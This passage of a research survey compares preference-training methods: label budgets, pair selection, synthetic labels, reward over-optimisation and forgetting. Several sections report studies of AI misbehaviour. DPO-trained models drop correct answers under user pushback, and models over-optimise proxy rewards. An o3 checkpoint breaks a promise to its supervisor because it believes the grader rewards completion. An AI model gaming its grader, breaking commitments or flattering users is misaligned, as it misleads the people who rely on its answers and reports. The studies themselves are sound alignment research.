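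| Year | Project | What people judged | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, robots | Video clips of simulated robots | 700 comparisons per task |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Video clips of games | 5,500 comparisons per game |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | The style of GPT-2's writing | 5,000 comparisons |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons |
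| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Answers to general instructions | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses for 33,207 prompts |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Chat, science, code and 13 languages | 40,476 comparisons, with 3 to 5 people judging each |

These counts use different units. Ranking nine responses takes much longer than choosing between two. NVIDIA's 40,476 comparisons required roughly 120,000 to 200,000 individual judgements. The time spent on each label varies even more. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two of Christiano's clips, so labelling for a whole task took at most about five hours. Stiennon's training set took thousands of hours, or roughly two minutes or more per comparison.

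Judging by these experiments, a small annotation budget is a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons for one narrow behaviour, such as a backflip or a writing style, and tens of thousands for a general assistant.

### Why a few thousand labels can be enough

Pretraining exposes a language model to plenty of warm and blunt advice before any annotator compares two replies to the panicking speaker, so the labels only have to teach it which kind annotators prefer, not how to write either. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) put the usual amount of preference data at tens of millions of tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining. InstructGPT could follow some instructions about code and in languages other than English, although Ouyang and colleagues had included very few of either in its fine-tuning data.

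The robots and game players that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 started as randomly initialised networks, so pretraining can't explain their results. The reward model reduced the number of labels needed because it could score every moment of behaviour after people had judged less than 1% of it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this cut human effort about a thousandfold. With 700 human labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

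Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) analysed this saving theoretically in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*. In their algorithm, people compare the behaviour of recent policies with that of a baseline policy, and the developer estimates the reward from their choices. The policy then goes through many updates, each of which needs many samples, while the reward estimate stays fixed. Only the estimate needs labels, so only a small fraction of the samples are labelled. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward has a fairly simple form, either a weighted sum of known features or a two-layer neural network. The assumption about the reward may be roughly right for warmth but probably isn't for factual accuracy.

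Researchers can measure how well a reward model extends human judgements to new material. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. A developer therefore doesn't need labels from everyone whose preferences resemble the annotators'.

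The benefit of adding labels soon diminishes. When Stiennon and colleagues varied the training set from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many labels raised it by about 3.3 points. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points and required no new labels. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single annotator, which left little room for improvement by this measure.

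It also matters when people give the labels. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent then moved into situations that the labels didn't cover, and the reward model scored them wrongly. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally over and over.

### Labelling the latest responses

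Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much a developer can save by labelling responses from the model as it changes. The team, at Google DeepMind, published the study in March 2026. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had been through SFT but not preference training. They had 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each, and tested four ways to collect and use the labels:

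| Version | Responses that get labels | When the models train |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random pairs from the SFT model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Random pairs from a policy that the team replaces every 25,600 labels | From scratch at each replacement |
| Online | Random pairs from the latest policy | A little after every 64 labels |
| Online with exploration | The most informative pairs from the latest policy | A little after every 64 labels |

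All four fit a reward model and then update the policy with a variant of REINFORCE. For a pair of responses, the reward model predicts the probability p that one beats the other. The update for that response is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by

p − 1/2 + ε

The offline and periodic versions leave out ε, a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives the warm reply a 70% chance of beating the blunt one. Without ε, the warm reply gets a weight of +0.2 and the blunt one −0.2. If ε were 0.01, the weights would be +0.21 and −0.19. Online training without ε improved the policy for a while and then ruined it, and adding ε prevented this collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the damage, but left a weaker model. The nudge slightly favours whatever the policy currently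 writes, so it may work by offsetting the tendency of paired updates to make both responses less probable.

The online versions also train the policy on many unlabelled pairs, using about 256 pairs in total for every 64 labels. Half come from the labelled prompts and include, for each prompt, the labelled pair and the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses. The other half come from 64 further prompts without labels, where the reward model's scores alone determine which responses are treated as better.

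To find informative pairs, the team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network predicted the outcome of every possible pairing of the 16 responses, and the team requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. If all 100 networks give one response a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, and another label would add little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label is evidence about which half is right. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the method avoided comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." and chose "positive" against "Neutral."

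Training with exploration on fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000. Earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reported reducing the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

The study bears on whether preference training needs reinforcement learning, but its offline and online versions used nearly the same reinforcement learning update, and both trained the policy on fresh responses. The offline version got no new labels on those responses, so its reward model never learned from the text that the improving policy wrote. The online versions also trained on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline version used random pairs, and some of the saving in labels may come from that stronger contrast. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on the choices, with no separate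 reward model. Their best attempt beat offline RLHF somewhat but fell well short of online training with a reward model.

All of these labels came from a simulator rather than people. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored both responses, and a random draw based on the Bradley-Terry formula picked the winner. Google had trained the simulator on real human feedback, which the study doesn't include in its label counts. The same simulator also judged the finished models, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would appear to be better. Simulated annotators don't get tired, reinterpret the instructions or disagree with each other about taste. The offline version was tested under the same conditions, so there may well still be a large saving with real people, but its size could be quite different.

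The paper's most striking figure is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results,

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curves, they predicted that a million labels with exploration would match a billion labels offline, a 1,000-fold saving. They had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve runs 5,000 times beyond the data. Between the measured comparison and the predicted one, exploration uses 50 times as many labels and offline training 5,000 times as many. This requires b to be about twice as large for exploration, and a modest error in either fit would change the answer enormously. The formula also assumes that offline training keeps improving towards a 100% win rate. The paper itself cites work by Hou and colleagues from 2024 that found very little benefit from substantially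 more preference data. If offline training levels off, no number of labels will catch up, and the ratio stops meaning much.

Using the method with human annotators would also change how a company buys labels. At 64 labels per update, collecting 20,000 labels takes about 310 rounds, and the model has to be updated after each round before the next questions can be generated. Suppliers that deliver labels in weekly batches can't work this way. The periodic version fits their schedule better, and it also beat offline training, but by a smaller margin.

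### Choosing pairs in advance

Han and colleagues looked for savings that work with batch labelling. They start from the fact that generating a response costs far less than having a person judge it, so a developer can generate many responses to each prompt, work out which pairs would be most informative, and send only those to annotators in a single batch.

Their criterion combines two things: how much a set of comparisons would reveal about each of the model's parameters, and how much an error in that parameter would harm the final policy. In the simplest version of the theory, a comparison reveals the difference between two responses' features. Two nearly identical replies reveal almost nothing, and two replies that differ only in warmth reveal something about warmth. The best design puts its labels where ignorance would do the most damage. Han and colleagues proved that the DPO policy's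 shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

tr( I · Σ⁺ ) / n

where I measures the harm from errors, Σ⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of the information in the chosen comparisons, and n is the number of labels. They also proved that no other way of learning from the same comparisons can do better on average by more than a constant factor. The ideal design depends on the very preferences the developer is trying to learn, so in practice they substitute the parameters of the starting model. This works if training won't move the model very far.

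In simulations with known rewards, the method produced policies 4–44% closer to the optimum than one rival selection method did, and 58–61% closer than another. Comparing the responses that the starting model was most likely to write worked badly, and this is roughly what developers do when they sample two responses per prompt.

The tests on language models were less demanding. With a budget of 175 comparisons, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, measuring success with a sentiment classifier. Choosing the best prompts out of 1,000, or the best pair out of eight responses per prompt, gave more positive reviews for the same drift from the starting model. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's public data. GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with the responses that the dataset marks as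 chosen. Models trained on the selected pairs won more of these comparisons than models trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. But this experiment only tested which part of an existing dataset to keep. It didn't test the main proposal, which is to generate a large pool of responses and label a few of the pairs.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts the Swiss chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar scores because a lopsided match reveals little. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, compares the pairs of items whose outcome looks closest to 50–50. The paper tested how well each method recovered the hidden scores of 100 simulated items. Random pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat the result Swiss InfoGain reached with fewer than 2,500, so Swiss InfoGain used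 about 86% fewer comparisons.

This simulation differs greatly from training a language model. Any of the 100 items could be compared with any other, and 2,500 comparisons included each item about 50 times. In preference data, people compare only responses to the same prompt, and most responses appear once or a few times. The pairing rule also treats every predicted toss-up as informative. If people are evenly split between lists and paragraphs, the rule will keep favoring a pair that differs in this way, however many labels it already has. DeepMind's rule would stop favoring the pair once its networks agreed on the even split. Annotators also probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which this simulation includes only as random noise.

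Selecting uncertain pairs for annotation can work worse than selecting pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues found this in some tasks in 2017, using a simple version with three reward models instead of 100 small networks. They called their version a crude approximation.

There is also a theoretical case where labelling fresh but unselected responses hardly helps at all. Xie and colleagues describe a starting model that almost never writes the best response. Under online DPO, that response may not turn up for anyone to judge. They proved that online DPO can fail in this way for as many as

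½ · exp( 1 / (8β) )

rounds. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01, for rewards on the scale of their example. Their method, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses typical of the starting model, which pushes the policy to try something else. In a preliminary experiment it matched other iterative versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. The problem is serious for a model that is supposed to discover a new proof. It matters much less for tone, because an SFT model that writes only blunt replies would be unusual.

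### The same money spent on people or on models

A developer can also save money by having a language model do the labelling. Comparisons of human and AI feedback have usually used the same number of examples of each, but *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) compared them at equal cost. It priced a human-labelled example at $1.30, and a synthetic pair at $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries.

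An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model whose only post-training was SFT generated the synthetic pairs. It first played a user with a randomly chosen persona, then wrote two candidate responses. Qwen3-32B judged each pair 32 times, with the response order shuffled, and the majority vote decided the winner. Judging accounted for about 99% of the cost, so fewer votes per pair would have made the data much cheaper still.

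| Budget | Human-labelled examples | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO. A separate model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. At every budget where the team tested both kinds, models trained on synthetic data did at least as well as those trained on human data.

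Synthetic data improved helpfulness mostly within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and adding more then stopped helping. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the synthetic examples came from one small generator and one judge, so later examples probably repeated what the models had already learned from earlier ones. Models trained on HelpSteer3 hardly improved with up to $1,000 of data. With $13,000 of data, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

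On summaries, human data never caught up. The best Llama result was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse than it had been before any training:

| Human-labelled summary examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
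| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Qwen could already summarise fairly well. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little fine-tuning damaged this ability before there was enough data to improve on it. Olmo and Llama started near zero, so their performance could hardly fall. A developer who runs a pilot with 200 examples could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the value of human data.

On average, nearly every mixture of human and synthetic data did worse than the better source alone. The team spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Even 5% of the budget bought about 64,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs, far more than the 9,500 human ones.

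The source of the human data also mattered. Models trained on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, performed worse than they had before that training. Restricting the topics, keeping only clear differences in score and removing repeated posts didn't fix this. Reddit comments can score well because they are jokes or were posted early, and they don't read like an assistant's answers.

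The experiment's design favours synthetic data in some ways and limits how widely the result applies. Each budget had to pay for the SFT examples as well as the preference pairs. With 76 human examples, a base model has barely learned to answer in the expected form, let alone in a preferred style. A developer who already has a good SFT model faces an easier problem. The team also filtered the synthetic helpfulness data to match the length of Anthropic's conversations, which supplied the test prompts, whereas HelpSteer3's examples are nearly six times as long on average. This difference in length can't fully explain the result, because Anthropic's own human data matched the test and still did worse than HelpSteer3.

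Alibaba had already trained the judge, Qwen3-32B, on preferences, so the price of a cent or two doesn't include the human feedback needed to create such a judge. Another language model picked the winner of each comparison. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, which was only 60% of the time for summaries. Its instructions for summaries told it to ignore tone and voice, so the summary half of the study can't show which labels are better for teaching tone and voice. The team ran each setting with only two random seeds, although the curves had the same shape both times. The trained models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger generator might raise the point at which synthetic data stops helping.

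### What the labels would cost

The figure of $1.30 is an estimate too. Banerjee and colleagues based it on an Anthropic project that spent at least $60,000 on about 39,000 to 45,000 examples of crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful answers. It covers only the annotators' labour. Varying the price from $1.00 to $1.60 didn't change their conclusions, but real prices vary much more. Christiano and colleagues valued about five hours of labelling at $36, the US minimum wage at the time, which is less than a cent for each of 5,000 labels. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports spending $40,000 on feedback for about 6,400 Reddit posts, or roughly $6.25 per post. That sum also paid for written comments and human evaluations of the results, so it isn't the price of a simple comparison.

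Applying these prices to the DeepMind result gives a rough idea of what exploration is worth:

| Number of labels | People, at $1.30 | Synthetic helpfulness pairs, at $0.0102 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $26,000 | $204 |
| 200,000 | $260,000 | $2,040 |

If the tenfold saving held with real annotators, it would be worth $234,000. NVIDIA had at least three people judge each pair, and using three would raise the cost of 20,000 labelled pairs to $78,000. Exploration also needs extra responses, but generating 16 for each of 20,000 prompts would cost less than $25 at the rates Banerjee and colleagues paid for text from an 8-billion-parameter model. The extra training would cost more.

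The table also shows that 200,000 synthetic pairs cost less than a tenth as much as 20,000 human labels. A developer who is happy with an existing model's preference judgments has little financial reason to choose comparisons carefully for human labeling, because AI labels are cheaper than human labels with or without careful selection. Careful selection is worthwhile when the developer wants information the available AI judges lack, such as how a particular group of users likes to receive bad news.

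## Side effects measured after training

Most of the tests so far measure how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers. Training can raise that rate and still make the model worse in ways the judge overlooks or the test doesn't cover. If dropping reinforcement learning avoided such side effects, DPO would have a second advantage over PPO besides needing less compute. Whether it does depends on where each fault comes from. The fault may be more common in the preferred answers of the training pairs, a score learned from the pairs may be inaccurate on unfamiliar answers, or the optimiser may introduce the fault. Switching from PPO to DPO changes the optimiser but keeps the same pairs, and DPO still learns an implicit score from them.

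### Over-optimisation of a learned score

The reward in RLHF is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", so training too hard on it can raise the score while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained much smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and checked the results with the large reward model.

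With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the true score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

PPO: d(α − β log d)

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, true quality would peak at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, about a third of the gain at the peak would be lost.

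Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the decline in quality. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, two extra points on the proxy would bring one extra point of quality, so quality would never fall. A decline requires another kind of error, such as much lower accuracy on unusual responses.

Larger proxies and more labels both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, and training one of them on the same data four times did not improve it. The KL penalty slowed the policy's drift but did not raise the true score for a given amount of drift, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

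Over-optimisation doesn't require reinforcement learning, since it also occurred with best-of-n, which doesn't update the language model. PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did to get the same improvement, but the two methods looked similar at equal proxy scores, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, who had led the work on DPO, and a different team tested whether this makes it safe from overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a relative of DPO whose loss stops falling once the margin is large enough. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models'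 summaries with those in the dataset.

With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models drifted, and the formula for PPO fitted the curves. When the constraint was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately. IPO deteriorated least and showed little or no over-optimisation at the largest size, which supports the argument for giving the margin a fixed target.

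The likely cause is that the DPO loss leaves the policy free to shift probability to responses outside the pairs. Contradictory labels make this worse. If one annotator prefers a warm reply to a blunt one and another prefers the blunt one, the loss is at its minimum when the policy splits evenly between the two, but also when it always writes a third reply that nobody has judged.

A developer who watches only the usual training statistics may miss the decline. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the chosen response predicted how good the summaries were. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

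He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with offline DPO but not with GRPO, which might have peaked beyond the range they tested. DPO therefore doesn't protect against over-optimisation, and a model that drifts far from its starting point may do worse when trained on fixed pairs than on fresh samples scored by a decent reward model. All three studies used a model to judge true quality, so the peaks might fall elsewhere with human judges.

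### Sycophancy carried by the preference pairs

Annotators who reward agreement can cause sycophancy, and OpenAI suspected that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to GPT-4o's. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a source that involves neither such annotators nor user ratings. They studied OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage (SFT, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

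The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected without naming an alternative, such as by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook gave a different answer. The figures below show how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such objections.

| After this stage | OLMo-3-7B | Tülu-3-8B |
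|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 7.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 33.0% | 5.3% |

OLMo 3 gave in to vague doubt from the user more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and the reinforcement learning that followed barely changed the rate. In Tülu 3, the rate fell at both stages. The test required models to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't say they were unsure. When the user named a particular wrong option rather than expressing vague doubt, OLMo 3 gave in about 95–98% of the time at every stage, starting with SFT.

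OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained on DPO pairs made in different ways. For about half of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs, the developers had Qwen3-32B write the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B write the rejected one, on the theory that a model can learn from the difference in quality. This method, called delta learning, needs no judge. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from 23 models to select the chosen and rejected ones. Tülu 3's pairs all came from a process similar to the second.

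Blank and colleagues trained OLMo's SFT checkpoint on each half separately. The rate reached 38.1% with the delta learning pairs and 21.1% with the GPT-judged ones. They also retrained Tülu 3 on its own prompts with responses from the two Qwen models, and its rate rose to 27.0% instead of falling. All of these runs used DPO, so the direction of the change must have come from the pairs.

The preference pairs do not appear to favor sycophancy. Only 4% of them are conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. A language model judge found that the chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones, 5.9% against 6.4%. When only one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that response was the rejected one 89% of the time.

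The sycophancy seems to come from the choice of authors. In delta learning, the label records which model wrote each response. The reward that best explains such labels is

log[ p_C(y) / p_R(y) ]

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models, the teachers, give to a response. DPO therefore pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes one teacher's writing from the other's. Qwen3-32B gives better answers than Qwen3-0.6B, but it is also about 22 times as likely to back down when a user objects.

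To test this, the team trained OLMo 3 on responses from 15 pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' own rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six of the pairs show the pattern:

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Rate of chosen teacher | Rate of rejected teacher | Rate of trained OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
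| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

The student trained on the original Qwen pair was nearly three times as sycophantic as the teacher it was meant to resemble. Llama-3.1-8B gave in far more often than Qwen3-32B, but the student trained on its pair was less sycophantic because the other model in the pair also gave in often. In the OLMo-2 rows, the smaller model is the more sycophantic one, and choosing its responses raised the student's rate. This helps to rule out the explanation that any large gap in ability makes a student sycophantic. Swapping the original labels does not solve the problem, because the resulting model also did much worse on the knowledge test.

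It is still unclear how a difference in ordinary answers turns into a tendency to back down in an argument. A developer can't remove this tendency by deleting a few bad examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible had little effect, and training on about 75,000 randomly chosen delta learning pairs was enough to reproduce the full increase.

The training objective also mattered. Imitating the chosen responses with SFT raised the rate to only 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. KTO reached 33.6%, SimPO 39.2% and ORPO 44.1%, so the problem affects methods that train the model towards one set of responses and away from another, with or without a reference model. Blank and colleagues didn't test RLHF by fitting a reward model to the same pairs and running PPO or GRPO against it. Such a reward model could also predict the labels by recognising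 the larger model's writing, so there is little reason to expect RLHF to avoid the problem.

No person labelled any of these pairs, which is an easily missed drawback of cheap synthetic data. Blank and colleagues suggest drawing chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, or from a large mixed pool. The models they trained all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they measured only one kind of sycophancy.

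### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and do that, a problem that is harder to blame on the data. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A simple game-playing agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, even though it has no concept of a reward. Reward-seeking can occur even when a model behaves as intended, as when a coding model decides not to cheat only because a grader would probably catch it.

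A model that behaves well only to earn reward looks the same as one that is actually well behaved until what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, created this conflict artificially by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used fine-tuning rather than the simpler method of stating these preferences in a prompt because a capable model might have recognised the test and played along.

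The team applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then needed the tool to finish its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
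|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader's preference more than the early one did. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever it read. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, including one that used realistic programming exercises.

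Højmark and colleagues suggest that the trait spreads because anticipating the grader increases reward in almost every training environment, whereas most other tricks work in only a few. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, provided the training tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a more general, formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Its contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

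*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning stage and didn't find the increase. This was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its tasks and starting model. Still, in the one model family where both tests exist, DPO had a measurable side effect, while reinforcement learning didn't cause this one.

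Side effects also depend on what the reward measures. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with one open model, but the effects were much weaker in others.

These studies are about reinforcement learning in general. The o3 run wasn't meant to teach the model human preferences, and coding tasks checked by hidden tests give a model an obvious reason to consider how it will be graded. A chat model trained with PPO might learn to reason about its reward model in the same way. DPO on fixed pairs never scores the model's own attempts, so it gives the model less opportunity to learn that predicting what will score well is rewarded. This is a plausible advantage of DPO, but none of these studies tested it by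 training one model with PPO and another with DPO on the same human preferences.

### Forgetting

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and there was no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. As GRPO improved the model at its new task, its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, most severely in mathematics.

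The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting best. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment, where changes in the model's weights predicted forgetting much less accurately.

Sampling from the model's own responses keeps this divergence small. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time and gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Keeping only its correct answers changes those probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence from the original model is then 0.69, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. If an SFT dataset contains only the rarer correct answer, a model that imitates it perfectly has a divergence of 1.61, though it is no more accurate.

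Lai and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they credited its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation on the science questions with four methods:

| Method | Trains on the model's own responses | Uses negative examples | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Imitating its own correct answers | Yes | No | Low |
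| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

The amount of forgetting depended on the source of the training responses. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour. A developer can therefore reduce forgetting without a reinforcement learning algorithm by training on the model's own successful attempts.

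The SimPO result is a reason for concern about offline preference training in general, but it may not apply fully to DPO. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model to limit drift, and in this experiment its wrong answers came from an outside model. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test DPO, and all their models were small.

Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that reinforcement learning finds the successful policy closest to the starting model assumes a reward of either 0 or 1. Once every answer is correct, such a reward stops changing the model. Under a reward model trained on human preferences, another answer usually scores slightly higher, so training can continue to change the model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A long run against a learned score could therefore lose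 much of the protection against forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues measured, unless the developer adds a penalty or stops early.

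## What published training recipes use

Published training recipes are observational evidence. They describe the method a team chose, often after unpublished trials, but seldom show what another method would have achieved. They are still worth comparing because they cover much larger models than most of the controlled experiments did, and developers often explain their choices.

| Model | Developer and date | Order of stages | Source of preference labels | How the labels shape the policy |
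|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI, 2022 | SFT | Human ratings of single responses | Imitation of the top-rated responses |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI, 2022 | SFT, RLHF | Human comparisons | PPO against a reward model |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta, 2024 | Six rounds of SFT and DPO | Human comparisons | Best-of-n imitation, then DPO |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Model size and GPT-4.1's judgements | DPO |
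| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA, April 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning on many tasks, then on software tasks, RLHF | Human comparisons, some newly collected | GRPO against a reward model |
| Rufus-Air | Amazon, September 2026 | SFT, six stages of reinforcement learning, RLHF | An existing open reward model | GRPO against that model |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | NVIDIA, October 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning on tasks and preferences together, distillation | Existing and newly collected preference data | RLHF, then imitation of a specialist model |

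### OpenAI's text-davinci models

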